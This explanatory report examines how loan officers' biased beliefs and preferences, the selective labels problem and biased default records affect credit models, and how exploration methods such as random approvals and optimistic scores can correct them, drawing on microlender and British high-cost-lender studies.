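Q_D is the quality implied by how many days late the borrower finally paid. Q_A is the quality implied by the share of instalments for which the lender recorded that the borrower had a positive attitude towards the debt. Q_H is the quality implied by how often family or friends helped with payments. Each α is the weight officers give to the corresponding part of the record.

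A hypothetical loan illustrates how the two biases work. The lender earns 400 units of its currency if the borrower repays and loses 2,600 if the borrower defaults. Dividing c by z gives the penalty in money, about 15.5 units of profit.

| Application | Applicant | Believed chance of repayment | Expected profit | Value after the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Woman | 90% | 100 | 100 |
| First | Man | 89% | 71 | 55 |
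| Second, with equally good records | Woman | 90% | 100 | 100 |
| Second, with equally good records | Man | 90% | 100 | 84 |

At the first application, the man loses 29 units because of the belief and another 15.5 because of the dislike. By the second, his repayment record has replaced the belief, but he still loses 15.5 units because of the dislike.

The officers' beliefs changed very quickly. The estimated weights on the three parts of the record add up to 0.9998, which leaves 0.0002 for the officer's earlier beliefs. The researchers first tried a standard model of gradual learning, but it didn't fit because officers relied too heavily on the latest record. They suggest this may be because microloan borrowers' finances are unstable, and that officers who handle mortgages or credit cards might change their minds more slowly.

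Nearly all of the weight, 0.978, is on the borrower's recorded attitude. This protects less well against bias than a record of payments, because staff have to judge whether someone sounded cooperative. If they are quicker to see a good attitude in a woman, the bias could return through the data meant to correct it. Men and women with the same number of past applications had similar attitude scores on average, which shows no obvious sign of this bias but does not prove that staff judged both sexes alike.

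The officers' belief was partly accurate, because women on the platform did default less often, but it was apparently exaggerated. When the researchers simulated officers who ignored sex in forming their beliefs, the lender's expected profit rose by 3.9%. Removing only the penalty against men raised it by 2.6%, and removing both biases raised it by 6.1%.

### What a model learned from the officers' loans

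For one month, the lender approved every applicant, so the researchers could measure the gap in true positive rates between all the men and women who would repay, including those whom officers would normally have rejected.

The researchers trained XGBoost models to predict default from the records of approved loans. They trained one model on loans approved with both biases present. For the others, they removed one or both biases from the officers' equations and simulated which applicants would then have received loans. Some of these applicants had actually been rejected, so they had no repayment record. The researchers filled in the missing outcomes by matching these applicants with others from the month of universal approval. They used two-thirds of that month's data for matching and kept the rest to test the models.

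The table shows the gap in true positive rates, in percentage points. A positive number means women who would repay were more likely to be approved than men who would.

| Biases present | Officers, all | Model, all | Officers, new applicants | Model, new applicants | Officers, repeat applicants | Model, repeat applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 9.69 | 7.49 | 12.31 | 6.86 | 5.13 | 2.05 |
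| Belief only | 6.94 | 6.20 | 8.62 | 4.66 | 3.85 | 2.30 |
| Preference only | 5.14 | 7.43 | 5.51 | 6.63 | 4.10 | 2.31 |
| Neither | 2.48 | 5.57 | 2.04 | 3.98 | 2.70 | 1.94 |

The model trained on biased loans had a gap of 7.49 points, compared with 9.69 for the officers. The difference was larger among new applicants, where the model's gap was little more than half the officers'. The lender's expected profit was also 10.7% higher with the model. These results support part of the optimistic argument, because the model avoided some of the officers' bias by learning from repayment rather than from their decisions. The improvement came from a single round of training, so it does not show that the bias would keep falling.

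Most of the model's remaining gap did not come from the officers' biases. Removing both biases cut the officers' gap by about three-quarters, from 9.69 to 2.48 points, but removing them from the training data cut the model's gap by only about a quarter, from 7.49 to 5.57 points. The rest must have another cause, such as women's better repayment record or other differences between the men and women in the data. If women are safer borrowers on average, more repayment records would not remove that part of the gap.

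The two biases also affected the model differently. Removing the belief had the larger effect on the officers' gap but lowered the model's by only 0.06 points, while removing the preference lowered the model's by 1.29 points. We would expect this if repayment data correct beliefs better than they correct the effects of dislike. One possible reason is that the belief kept men out mainly at their first application, whereas the preference counted against them every time they applied. But the researchers tested the statistical significance of such changes only for repeat applicants, and none was significant.

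Rambachan and Roth's bias reversal, which would have made the model trained on biased loans more favourable to men, did not appear. This may be because the officers in the equations have no information that is missing from the file.

The model's overall gap of 7.49 points is larger than its gap for either new or repeat applicants. This could happen if, among applicants who would repay, a larger share of women than men were repeat applicants, and the model approved repeat applicants more readily. Women would then have an additional advantage in the overall figure.

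### Why the gap was smaller for repeat applicants

Among officers, the gap was 12.31 points for new applicants and 5.13 for repeat applicants. In simulations, removing the officers' biased belief reduced the gap by 6.80 points for new applicants but only 1.03 for repeat applicants. Removing their biased preference reduced it by 3.69 and 1.28 points. The belief therefore contributed more to the gap than the preference did among new applicants, but slightly less among repeat applicants.

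The effect of the preference also shrank, although the penalty was the same for everyone. A fixed penalty changes fewer decisions when the other evidence is strong. The small remaining effect of the belief may come from repeat applicants whom officers had rejected before. These applicants still had no repayment record, so officers would have judged them on the same belief as the first time.

Learning explains only part of the fall in the gap. The researchers acknowledge that differences between new and repeat applicants also contributed. The lender barred anyone who defaulted from applying again, and applicants with a record had already passed an officer's scrutiny at least once. The men who returned with a good record were therefore a selected group, and may have resembled the women more closely than male applicants in general did.

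The researchers recommend training officers to eliminate their bias, then using officers for new applicants and a model for repeat ones. This follows from the bottom row of the table, where unbiased officers have a smaller gap than the model for new applicants (2.04 points against 3.98) and a larger one for repeat applicants (2.70 against 1.94). But the researchers removed the officers' bias by setting two numbers in an equation to zero, and did not test whether any training programme could remove it from real officers. The model had a smaller gap than the officers as they actually were, for both new and repeat applicants.

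### How reliable the estimates are

The finding that preference-based bias persists rests partly on the assumption that the penalty c is constant. Under that assumption, any bias that fades after a loan counts as belief, and any bias that remains counts as preference. An officer who refused to give up a false belief about men would therefore look like one who disliked them. If dealing with reliable male borrowers made officers less hostile, that change would count as a corrected belief.

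The officers' gaps are also simulated. The lender approved everyone during the test month, so the researchers used their equations to predict what officers would have decided. They measured the officers' gap on all of that month's applicants but the model's gap only on the third they had kept for testing, so small differences between the two gaps could reflect differences between the samples.

Matching adds another uncertainty because it assumes that a rejected applicant would have behaved like someone from the test month with similar recorded characteristics. If officers rejected a man because of something the file did not record, his match might have been a safer borrower. Because the lender approved everyone in the test month, this is less of a problem than it would be if rejected applicants were matched with borrowers whom officers had chosen to approve. However, economic conditions or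 the mix of applicants could have differed between that month and the earlier ones.

The estimates changed considerably between versions of the study. *Uncovering the Source of Evaluation Bias in Micro-Lending* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) used the same 311,200 applications and reported the following gaps for officers.

| Biases present | 2021 version | 2022 version |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 13.82 | 9.69 |
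| Belief only | 13.19 | 6.94 |
| Preference only | 5.89 | 5.14 |
| Neither | 5.25 | 2.48 |

The 2021 version removed the biases by holding women to the officers' standard for men, while the 2022 version held men to the standard for women. Beliefs mattered more than preferences in both, but removing the preference reduced the gap by 0.63 points in the 2021 version and 2.75 points in the 2022 version. The direction of the results is therefore more reliable than the exact size of either bias.

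The final version of *Human-Algorithmic Bias* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), published in *Management Science*, supports the main conclusions. Both biases favoured women, models with no fairness adjustment reduced the bias in human decisions, and removing both biases from the training data made the models fairer still. The abstract also reports that the effect of removing them differed greatly between new and repeat applicants. It gives no percentages, so the gaps for the models and for new and repeat applicants come from the 2022 version.

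All three versions concern one lender whose officers favoured women, but officers can also disadvantage women. *Does Automatic Loan Approval Reduce Gender Bias in SME Lending?* (2026) examined a Peruvian bank that automatically offered loans to small and medium-sized businesses whose applicants scored above a threshold on a psychometric test. Officers assessed the applicants who scored below it, and among these, women were less likely than men to take out loans. This result concerns the effect of officers' discretion, not whether repayment records would have corrected the bias.

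A bias against men may also be easier to correct than a bias against a small minority. More than four-fifths of the Asian lender's applicants were men, so even biased officers approved many men whose repayment a model could learn from. A lender that has made few loans to immigrants would have much less evidence to correct a mistake about them.

### From returning borrowers to retrained models

The officers learned about individual men without becoming less biased against men in general. The gap between women's and men's approval rates did not shrink over the 33 months. Although thousands of men repaid their loans during that time, later applicants without a record apparently faced the same disadvantage for being men as earlier ones had. These approval rates are not adjusted for risk, so a changing mix of applicants could have hidden some improvement. The equations cannot show whether the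 bias declined, because they assume that officers' starting belief about men stayed the same throughout.

A model could in principle do better. Each time a lender retrains it, it re-estimates how often men and women with similar files repay, and it can apply the result to people who have never borrowed. The microlender study did not test this, because it compared models trained on different versions of the same history.

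A search found no studies from 2025 or 2026 that followed a real lender's model through several retrainings. Researchers have simulated the process instead. *FairSense* (2025) drew Black and White loan applicants from a dataset of FICO credit scores and modelled a lender that uses score thresholds to approve or reject them. It tracked how the approval gap and the difference in average credit scores changed as earlier decisions affected later ones. Such a simulation can reveal conditions under which unfairness grows, but its results depend on the researchers' chosen rules for how borrowers and scores respond.

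Officers and models can learn from a borrower's repayment only after someone grants a first loan. Bohren and colleagues warn that people who are judged more harshly at the outset may never reach the stage at which their record could help them. At the microlender, almost 86,000 people applied only once, and officers rejected about two-thirds of them. The lender never learned which of those it rejected would have repaid. It could observe repayment by people it would normally have rejected only during the month when it approved everyone.

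## Why rejected applicants can stop the correction

A lender has no repayment records for the applicants it rejects, so it can retrain its model every month and still learn nothing new about the kinds of applicants it keeps rejecting. This is called the selective labels problem, a term that *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) credits to a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and co-authors.

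### Why overestimates get corrected and underestimates do not

Suppose a lender earns $100 when a borrower repays and loses $300 when one defaults. It breaks even if 75% of its borrowers repay. The lender starts with a belief about each group's repayment rate and gives that belief the same weight as the records of 20 past loans. After n new loans, its estimate is

estimate = (20 × starting belief + n × observed repayment rate) / (20 + n)

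The lender believes that 80% of one group will repay, but the true rate is 70%, so it loses an average of $20 on each loan to the group. If borrowers repay at exactly the true rate, the lender's estimate falls to 75% after 20 loans and below 75% after 21, so it stops lending to the group.

It believes that 70% of another group will repay, but the true rate is 90%. Seven loans would be enough to raise the estimate above 75%:

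(20 × 70% + 7 × 90%) / 27 = 75.2%

But at 70% the lender makes no loans to this group, so n stays at zero and the estimate never changes.

| | Overrated group | Underrated group |
|---|---|---|
| Starting belief | 80% | 70% |
| True repayment rate | 70% | 90% |
| Loans needed to change the decision | 21 | 7 |
| Loans the lender makes | 21 | 0 |
| Final estimate | 74.9% | 70% |

The larger mistake persists, even though correcting it would take a third as many loans as the smaller one. The lender gives up an average of $60 for each member of the underrated group it rejects, but this loss doesn't appear in its accounts.

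This can happen without prejudice. Suppose a lender correctly believes that 80% of a group will repay, and revises its estimate after every loan. If the first two borrowers default, which has a 4% chance, the estimate falls to 72.7% and the lender stops lending to the group. If they had repaid, the estimate would have risen above 80%, but the lender would have kept lending, and the results of those loans would have brought the estimate back towards 80%.

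A lender can still get some evidence about a group it underrates if some members have files strong enough to qualify for loans. Suppose it expects members with strong files to repay 76% of the time, six points above its estimate for the group's average. It lends to them, and 96% repay. If its model applies the same correction to the whole group, seven such loans also raise its estimate for the average member above 75%. But if the model estimates repayment for strong files separately, the loans change only that estimate, and Rosa still gets no loan if her file is average.

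A less strict cut-off also lets the lender learn about applicants it would otherwise reject. If it lowered the cut-off to 70% for a while, the first seven loans to the underrated group would reveal its mistake. If its low estimate of the group had been right, those seven loans together would have lost $140 on average.

### How employers without prejudice can shut out a minority

Komiyama and Noda proved in *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (2020) that this kind of trap can arise in a job market where no employer is prejudiced and the groups are equally skilled. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022), a survey of the economic literature, describes such situations as learning traps.

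In the model, firms take turns hiring one worker each from a set of candidates. A worker's skill depends on observable characteristics, such as test scores, plus chance. Firms do not know how much weight each characteristic deserves, so they estimate the weights from records of all past hires, which every firm can see. They estimate the weights separately for each group because the same evidence can mean different things. For example, recommendation letters follow different customs in different cultures. The true weights are the same for both groups, but the firms do not know this.

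Each firm hires the candidate with the highest estimated skill. It has no reason to take a chance on anyone else, because only later firms would benefit from what it learned. If the first workers hired from the minority group happen to perform badly, firms underestimate the whole group. Komiyama and Noda call it "perpetual underestimation" when no firm hires from the group again after an initial sample.

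They found that the outcome depends on how many candidates each group has. If every firm sees one candidate from each group, firms eventually stop underestimating minority candidates. Sometimes the majority candidate is so weak that the firm hires the minority candidate despite underrating them, and the new record improves the estimate. The total loss from hiring the wrong people grows roughly with the square root of the number of hires. With a hundred times as many hires, the total loss is only about ten times as large, so the loss per hire shrinks towards zero. Firms learn faster when candidates differ more from one another.

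The result changes if each firm sees one minority candidate and many majority candidates. For a million hires, about 20 majority candidates are enough for the best of them to almost always look better than the underrated minority candidate, so firms may never hire from the minority again. The probability of this falls very slowly as the number of hires grows. Komiyama and Noda proved this for the case where firms observe a single characteristic.

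The second result does not transfer directly to lending, because a lender can approve everyone above its cut-off and Rosa does not have to beat 20 other applicants. A small minority is still at a disadvantage, because a lender with few records of a group is more likely to be misled by bad luck. Lenders also have a stronger incentive to experiment than the firms in the model, which each hire only once. A bank that discovers that a group repays reliably can profit from lending to it for years.

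### Models that retrain without recovering

*Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (Chien, Roberts and Ustun, 2023) simulates a lender that keeps retraining its model on its own borrowers. In the paper, "censoring" means that the model rejects everyone with certain features in every period. The lender never sees whether these applicants would have repaid, so it can't check whether the rejections are correct.

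To create the problem, the researchers deleted everyone in one group who had repaid, so every member of that group in the first model's training data had defaulted. The lender then received 100 new applications in each of 12 periods, approved anyone with a predicted chance of repayment above 50%, and retrained the model on the outcomes. The researchers repeated this for eight different relationships between applicants' features and repayment.

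Retraining alone did not solve the problem in any of the eight cases. The lender approved between 0% and 2.7% of the group, compared with 33.5% to 65.5% when the starting data were complete. The table shows one of these cases. Accuracy is the chance that the model gives a higher rank to a person who repays than to one who defaults.

| Starting data | Accuracy on the lender's own records | Accuracy on all applicants | Share of the group approved |
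|---|---|---|---|
| Group's good borrowers missing | 0.795 | 0.671 | 0% |
| Complete | 0.779 | 0.777 | 58.6% |

When the researchers tested the sound model and the faulty one on the lender's own records, the faulty one appeared slightly more accurate. A lender that relied on this test would have no reason to suspect a problem.

Deleting all of a group's good borrowers is an extreme assumption, since even biased officers usually approve some members of a group. But milder causes had the same effect. In one simulation, tightening the approval standard once, at the start, shut the group out in every later period. A lender that becomes cautious during a recession could therefore keep rejecting a group long after the recession ends.

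Kilbertus and colleagues showed that collecting more records of the same kind of borrower does not help. They simulated a new bank using the distribution of American FICO credit scores, which ran from 300 to 820 in their data. The bank needed 70% of its borrowers to repay. It first lent only to people who scored above a chosen threshold, then trained a model on their repayment and used it to decide on everyone. When the threshold was 650 or higher, the model's decisions were essentially useless, however many loans the bank had made. With lower thresholds, they could be nearly as profitable as possible.

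The high thresholds produced equal approval rates for Black and White applicants, so equal approval rates are not evidence that a model has learned who repays.

Kilbertus and colleagues also proved that a lender can never reach the best rule if its initial rule is too strict and no update ever approves a kind of applicant whom the previous version rejected. This can happen when a learning method changes a model only in response to errors and the model makes no errors on the lender's borrowers. Real loan records include outcomes the model didn't predict, so retraining usually changes its predictions for rejected applicants a little. However, those changes are based on other people's loans and may make the predictions less accurate.

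### Whether competing lenders supply the missing evidence

Rosa can apply to a second lender. If it approves her and reports her payments, her credit record improves and the first lender may approve her next time. The first lender can also correct its model if it obtains the second lender's records of many borrowers like her.

This depends on the rival making different mistakes. Suppose each of three lenders wrongly rejects 40% of reliable self-employed applicants. If their mistakes are independent, all three reject only 6.4% of these applicants (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). If they use the same model, all three reject the same 40%, and nobody learns that these people would have repaid.

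Farboodi, Kondor and Kurlat (2026), in *Credit Markets with New Screening Technologies*, studied what overlapping mistakes do to the price of credit. What appears to be an earlier draft, *Equilibrium Spillover of Big Data* (Farboodi, Kondor and Kurlat, 2025), describes the theory in detail. Each borrower is either good, and always repays, or bad, and always defaults. Borrowers also differ in opacity, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how hard they are to assess. A lender recognises a good borrower if

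opacity < β + α × (1 − β)

Here α is the precision the lender paid for, and β is the basic level of screening technology that all lenders share. If β is 0.5, a lender with a precision of 0.2 recognises good borrowers with an opacity below 0.6, and one with a precision of 0.6 recognises those below 0.8. If Rosa's opacity is 0.9, both reject her. If a more precise lender misses a good borrower, a less precise lender misses them too.

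The market then divides into three parts. Some lenders charge a low rate and serve good borrowers who are easy to assess. Others invest heavily in screening and charge more, with higher rates for borrowers who are harder to assess. The rest lend mostly without screening, at the highest rate. In the October 2026 version of *Lending models that make similar mistakes can reshape borrowing costs*, Nordqvist (2026) reports that every borrower eventually gets credit, but the average borrower may pay more than if lenders' mistakes were independent, even if each lender is just as accurate.

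The theory suggests that similar models could push reliable borrowers like Rosa into expensive loans. It does not show whether rivals would correct a biased model, because each lender chooses only once and nobody learns from repayment. It also does not divide borrowers into social groups. The expensive loans would leave repayment records, but those might be misleading because real borrowers are more likely to default at higher interest rates. Rosa's record with a high-cost lender could therefore understate how well she would repay a cheaper loan.

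Lenders also have reason to be wary of applicants whom a rival has rejected. *Inefficiently Low Screening with Walrasian Markets* (Hachem, 2020) shows in theory that well-informed lenders who keep only good borrowers leave a worse pool for other lenders. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Competition and Selection in Credit Markets* reports that greater competition in the car loan market is associated with higher prices for high-risk borrowers.

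Some rivals lend to people banks avoid. *Fintech Borrowers*, a study of personal loans, found that fintech lenders gained market share by lending first to riskier borrowers and then to safer ones. But their borrowers defaulted more often than bank customers with the same characteristics. A bank that used fintech repayment records to judge its own rejected applicants might be too pessimistic about them.

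Evidence on whether banks that use AI seek out unfamiliar borrowers is mixed. Spiegel (2026), in *How AI Adoption Might Affect Bank Lending*, reports that heavier AI use at US banks is associated with a smaller share of lending to small businesses, which often depends on personal relationships and other information that is hard to record. *U.S. Banks' Artificial Intelligence and Small Business Lending* (2025) found that banks using more AI lent more to distant small businesses, about which they had less such information. Both findings could be true, since a bank can lend more to distant firms while the small-business share of its total lending falls. Neither study shows how rejected applicants would have repaid.

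Even sharing all records may not be enough. The firms in Komiyama and Noda's model see every past hire and still fall into the trap, because each would rather let another firm take the risk. A lender that takes a chance on Rosa faces a similar problem if rivals can see that she repaid and then offer her a cheaper loan. *BigTech-Bank Collaborations in the Lending Market* proposes a solution in which large technology companies lend to risky borrowers first and then sell the borrowers' credit histories to banks, so that they are paid for the evidence their loans produced.

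### Guessing the outcomes of rejected applicants

Lenders can also estimate how rejected applicants would have repaid if approved, a practice known as reject inference. Suppose officers received applications from 100 immigrants with similar files and approved 20, of whom 18 repaid. The estimated repayment rate for all 100 depends on what the lender assumes about the 80 it rejected.

| Assumption about the 80 rejected applicants | Estimated repayment rate for all 100 |
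|---|---|
| All would have defaulted | 18% |
| They would have defaulted twice as often as the borrowers | 82% |
| They would have repaid as often as the borrowers | 90% |
| All would have repaid | 98% |

The records are consistent with every row. A lender that needs 75% of borrowers to repay would reject the group under the first row's assumption and approve it under any of the others. Treating rejections as defaults passes the officers' prejudice on to the model. Assuming that rejected applicants would repay as often as approved applicants with similar files is too optimistic if the officers noticed warning signs they did not write down.

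James Heckman, the economist who criticised in-person audits, developed a method meant to detect such unrecorded information, using one equation to predict approval and another to predict repayment. If borrowers whom officers approved despite weak files repaid better than those files would suggest, the officers probably knew something favourable about them, so the lender should expect worse repayment from rejected applicants with the same files. *Writing Quality and Soft Information in the GenAI Age* (Cong, Guo and colleagues, 2024, updated January 2026) introduced a "deep" version of this correction in a study of an online credit platform.

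Heckman's method works best when some factor affects the chance of approval but not the chance of repayment. Otherwise its results depend heavily on assumptions about the shape of the approval and repayment equations. Randomly assigning applicants to loan officers can provide such a factor, because being assigned a strict officer makes Rosa less likely to get a loan but no less likely to repay one.

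### Comparing strict and lenient officers

Comparing lenient and strict loan officers shows how likely some rejected applicants were to repay. In the earlier example, two officers each saw 100 immigrants. The lenient officer approved ten more than the strict one, and nine of those ten repaid, so the strict officer was rejecting people who were very likely to repay.

The lender can use the same officers to test a model:

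1. Start with the 60 immigrants approved by the lenient officer, six of whom defaulted.
2. Have the model reject the ten it considers riskiest. Suppose four of those ten defaulted.
3. Compare the remaining 50 borrowers with the strict officer's 50.

Two of the model's borrowers defaulted, compared with five of the strict officer's, so the model chose better at the same approval rate. The comparison uses only real outcomes, and the lender made no new loans for it.

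Like the outcome test, this comparison works only if the officers see similar applicants. It provides no information about the 40 immigrants whom even the lenient officer rejected. If strict and lenient officers alike reject the same people, comparing the officers cannot show whether those rejections are justified.

Automation can remove this source of evidence. Because loan officers disagree, some applicants with weak files get loans. Software with a fixed cut-off is more consistent, but it rejects everyone below it, so the lender collects no repayment records for those applicants. The lender can keep using the officers' old records, but these become less relevant as the economy and the mix of applicants change.

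### Approving applicants in order to learn

The most direct remedy is exploration, in which the lender approves some applicants the model would reject and tracks whether they repay. Methods differ in how they choose these applicants, which greatly affects the cost.

#### Random approvals

The simplest method is to approve a small random share of rejected applicants. The lender doesn't need to know which group it has misjudged. But if that group is small, most of the loans go to other people.

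Suppose the underrated group from the first example makes up 1% of rejected applicants, and the lender approves 1% of its rejections at random. To make seven loans to the group, it must make about 700 random loans out of 70,000 rejections. If 60% of the other 693 borrowers repay, the lender loses an average of $60 per loan on them, or about $41,600. To recover that money, it would need to make nearly 700 more loans to the group, at an average profit of $60. If the group made up 30% of rejected applicants, about 23 random loans would be enough to include seven to the group.

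In the simulations by Chien and colleagues, approving a random 1% of rejected applicants raised the censored group's approval rate to between 12.1% and 27.1%, depending on the case. This was well below the rate with complete starting data, but the comparison is rough because rejected applicants could reapply in these simulations.

The researchers also tried favouring applicants with the lowest predicted chance of repayment, because ordinary retraining is least likely to reach them. This worked better than purely random approval in five of the eight cases and worse in the other three. In two of those, it approved only 1.2% of the group. Favouring the lowest scores helps if the model has badly underrated the group, but wastes loans if the group is just below the cut-off.

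Another option is to tell rejected applicants what they could change to get approved. In the case shown in the earlier table, this raised the group's approval rate to 41.6%, or 53.0% when combined with random approvals. The researchers assumed that every rejected applicant would make the changes. Rosa might pay off a credit card, but she cannot quickly build ten years of American credit history. When applicants in the group could not make the required change, the group remained shut out. Some changes may also improve an applicant's score without making repayment more likely.

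#### Optimistic scores for little-known groups

A lender can make fewer unnecessary loans by exploring only where it is uncertain. It gives each group a score based on the highest repayment rate that is still plausible, rather than on its best estimate. Statisticians call this an upper confidence bound. A simple version for the break-even example is

optimistic score = estimate + √(estimate × (1 − estimate) / (21 + n))

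The lender estimates that 70% of the underrated group would repay. Before it makes any new loans, it adds a 10-point bonus for uncertainty, which raises the group's score to 80%, above the 75% needed for approval. If the true rate is 90%, the estimate passes 75% without the bonus after seven loans. If the true rate is 70%, the bonus shrinks as records accumulate, and the score drops below 75% after 64 loans. By then the lender has lost about $1,280. For a group with 10,000 past loans, the bonus would be less than half a point.

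Komiyama and Noda proposed this method for hiring. Because firms in their model do not benefit from what later firms learn, the government pays a subsidy equal to the difference between a worker's optimistic and ordinary scores. The total subsidy grows roughly with the square root of the number of hires. They also designed a version that ends the subsidy once firms have enough data about a group, which keeps the total almost constant. They cite work by Bergman and co-authors in which a similar method for choosing whom to interview improved both the quality and the diversity of the job applicants selected.

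A lender that gave applicants the bonus for being immigrants would be basing decisions on national origin, which is disparate treatment. It could instead give the bonus to any applicant whose kind of file is rare in its records. This might reach many of the same people, but it would miss groups the lender has misjudged if their files look ordinary.

#### Randomised decision rules

Kilbertus and colleagues recommend rules that give every kind of applicant at least some chance of approval. A lender might approve everyone above its cut-off, one in five applicants just below it, and one in 50 of the rest. When it retrains the model, it weights each loan by

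1 / chance of approval

A loan to someone with a one-in-50 chance of approval therefore counts 50 times, to represent that applicant and 49 similar ones whom the lender rejected. The researchers proved that, given enough data, a lender using such rules can get as close as it likes to the best possible rule. Approving every fiftieth applicant in a category, instead of choosing at random, would also work.

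The large weights make the model unstable if the lender has few records. One unexpected default would count as 50 defaults, which could make a whole category of applicants look unsafe. The lender also has to know each applicant's chance of approval. It can set that chance in its own software, but it can't work it out for past decisions by officers who relied on unrecorded impressions.

### Whether exploration harms borrowers

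A lender that approves people it expects to default is experimenting with their finances. Chien and colleagues warn that a default can ruin a borrower's credit score and block future loans. Applicants may also take the offer as a sign that the lender believes they can repay. Favouring applicants with the lowest scores puts most of this risk on those least able to bear it. *Fintech Borrowers* found that fintech customers soon took on more new debt than other borrowers, so even a cheaper loan did not lower their borrowing costs for long.

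The number of defaults depends on the method. In the random-approval example, the lender would make seven loans to the underrated group and 693 to other borrowers, about 277 of whom would default. With optimistic scores, the seven loans would lead to less than one default on average. If the lender's low opinion of the group had been correct, about 19 borrowers would default before the lender stopped.

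Refusing to explore also harms people. The lender in the example rejected 70,000 applicants. About 700 of them belonged to the underrated group, and roughly 630 of those would have repaid. These people lost the chance to borrow and build a credit record, but the loss does not appear in any dataset.

Random approval also treats identical applicants differently. If the lender rejects Rosa but approves another electrician with the same application by lottery, it will struggle to give her a useful reason. Kilbertus and colleagues note that some forms of exploration may be less acceptable to society than others.

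A lender can reduce the damage from defaults by starting with small loans. If Rosa defaults on $500, both she and the lender lose less than if she defaults on $8,000. But repaying $500 is weaker evidence that she could repay the $8,000 she needs for the van.

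## When the record of defaults is itself biased

Even if a lender knew what repayment record every applicant would have, including those it rejects, it could still misjudge a group, because default records reflect decisions as well as payments. The lender chooses what counts as a default and sets the interest rate, a collector grants or refuses extra time, and a clerk or computer reports the result to a credit bureau. If any of these steps treats groups differently, the record has label bias.

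### Why more records do not help

Suppose 1,000 people in each of two groups borrow on the same terms, and 20% of each group falls seriously behind on payments. Collectors grant extensions to half the struggling borrowers in group A and a quarter of those in group B. An extension moves the due date, so the lender does not record these borrowers as defaulting.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
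| Borrowers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Fall seriously behind | 200 | 200 |
| Receive an extension | 100 | 50 |
| Recorded defaults | 100 | 150 |
| Recorded default rate | 10% | 15% |

More loans reduce the role of chance in these figures but not the effect of the collectors' decisions. The margin of error on group B's recorded default rate is about 7 percentage points with 100 loans, 0.7 points with 10,000, and 0.07 with a million. The lender becomes more certain that group B's default rate is 15%, even though group B's borrowers run into trouble exactly as often as group A's. If the lender rejects anyone with a predicted default risk above 12%, it will reject group B's applicants.

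A calibration check would not reveal the problem. If the model can tell the groups apart, directly or through clues such as postcodes, it predicts default rates of 10% for group A and 15% for group B, which match the records. If it cannot tell them apart, it predicts 12.5% for everyone, and the check wrongly suggests that it underestimates group B's risk. A lender that adjusted the model to match the records would add the collectors' bias to a model that had treated the groups equally.

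In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) examined about 80,000 personal loans from an American fintech platform and concluded that its model underestimated the risk of Black borrowers and overestimated that of women. Adding race and gender to the model would remove both errors, but it would break fair-lending law. Besides the default record, annual returns supported the finding about Black borrowers, whose loans earned 7.7%, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. But returns can carry some of the same bias as default records, because a borrower who gets less help after missing a payment may also pay back less.

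Besides hiding a missed payment, an extension may give the borrower time to recover. If so, some of group A's better record is real. Group B's borrowers might have recovered too if collectors had treated them the same way, but the records cannot show how many.

### A label that measures the wrong thing

A lender wants to know how much a customer will be worth, but finding out may take years. It can instead use an early result, such as whether the customer defaults within a few months. If that result predicts customers' value less accurately for one group than for another, using it can produce bias even when all the default records are correct.

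Dobbie and colleagues found this problem at the British high-cost lender whose officers were biased against immigrant and older applicants. The lender offered loans of £200 to £2,000, usually for less than six months, at an average annual interest rate of about 600%. After a month, customers in good standing could top up their loan to its original size. Repayment of the first loan explained only about a quarter of the variation in long-run profit, which depended more on whether customers kept borrowing over the next year or two.

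The lender paid its officers a salary and a bonus that rose with the number of loans they made and fell with the number that defaulted in the first few months. Officers earned nothing extra for long-run profit. Dobbie and colleagues attribute this to staff turnover, which reached 62% over six months, since few officers would have stayed long enough to collect such a reward.

#### Two outcomes, two answers

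The study covers 45,507 first-time applications to 254 officers between May 2012 and December 2014. A receptionist assigned each applicant to an officer by rotation. Native-born applicants could get any officer in the branch, while immigrants got one who shared their ethnic background. An applicant's chance of getting a loan was 36 percentage points higher with the most lenient officer than with the strictest. The researchers used these differences in leniency to run the outcome test on marginal applicants, once with long-run profit as the outcome and once with default on the first loan.

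| Marginal applicants compared | Difference in long-run profit | Difference in default on the first loan |
|---|---|---|
| Immigrant minus native-born | +£570 | −2.5 points |
| Older minus younger | +£348 | −14.4 points |
| Women minus men | −£10 | −8.3 points |

Marginal native-born applicants earned the lender £197 each, so marginal immigrants were almost four times as profitable. By this measure, the officers were rejecting immigrants and older people the lender should have accepted. The profit differences for immigrants and older applicants were statistically significant, but none of the differences in default were, so the officers appear unbiased by the measure that determined their bonus.

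However, the default results are much less precise than the profit results, with a margin of error of about 22 points for immigrants and 20 for older applicants. The officers could have held either group to a noticeably stricter standard on defaults without the test detecting it.

The profit figures have a weakness too. They subtract what the lender paid out from what it received, but leave out the cost of serving each customer. Dobbie and colleagues consider the gaps too large for such costs to explain. They also discounted profits from immigrants and older people more heavily, in case lending to them was riskier. The bias remained even when the discount rate for these groups was 50 percentage points higher than for other customers.

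#### How a bonus can create bias

Dobbie and colleagues explain the bias with a simple model in which officers are neither prejudiced nor misinformed. An officer approves an applicant if

b × β × expected long-run profit ≥ t

Here b is the size of the bonus, t is the officer's cost of approving a loan, and β measures how closely the early result follows long-run profit in the applicant's group. Rearranging the formula gives the profit an officer requires before making a loan:

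required profit = t / (b × β)

Suppose t/b is £190, and β is 1 for native-born applicants but only 0.25 for immigrants. The officer then requires £190 from a native-born applicant and £760 from an immigrant. This difference of £570 is close to the one the researchers found. Competition may not remove this bias, because a rival that pays its officers the same way will have the same problem.

A borrower like Rosa shows why β might be lower for immigrants. A client pays her late, so she misses a payment in the second month. She catches up, repays the loan and borrows twice more. The lender makes a good profit, but the officer loses part of a bonus. Immigrant and older applicants at the British lender had lower credit scores than others with the same income, which suggests they had less money in reserve. The researchers lacked the data to test this.

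Other results support the theory. Among applicants with the same predicted risk of early default, predicted long-run profit was £38 higher for immigrants than for native-born applicants, and £24 higher for older applicants than for younger ones. It did not differ in this way between men and women, and there was no sign of bias by gender.

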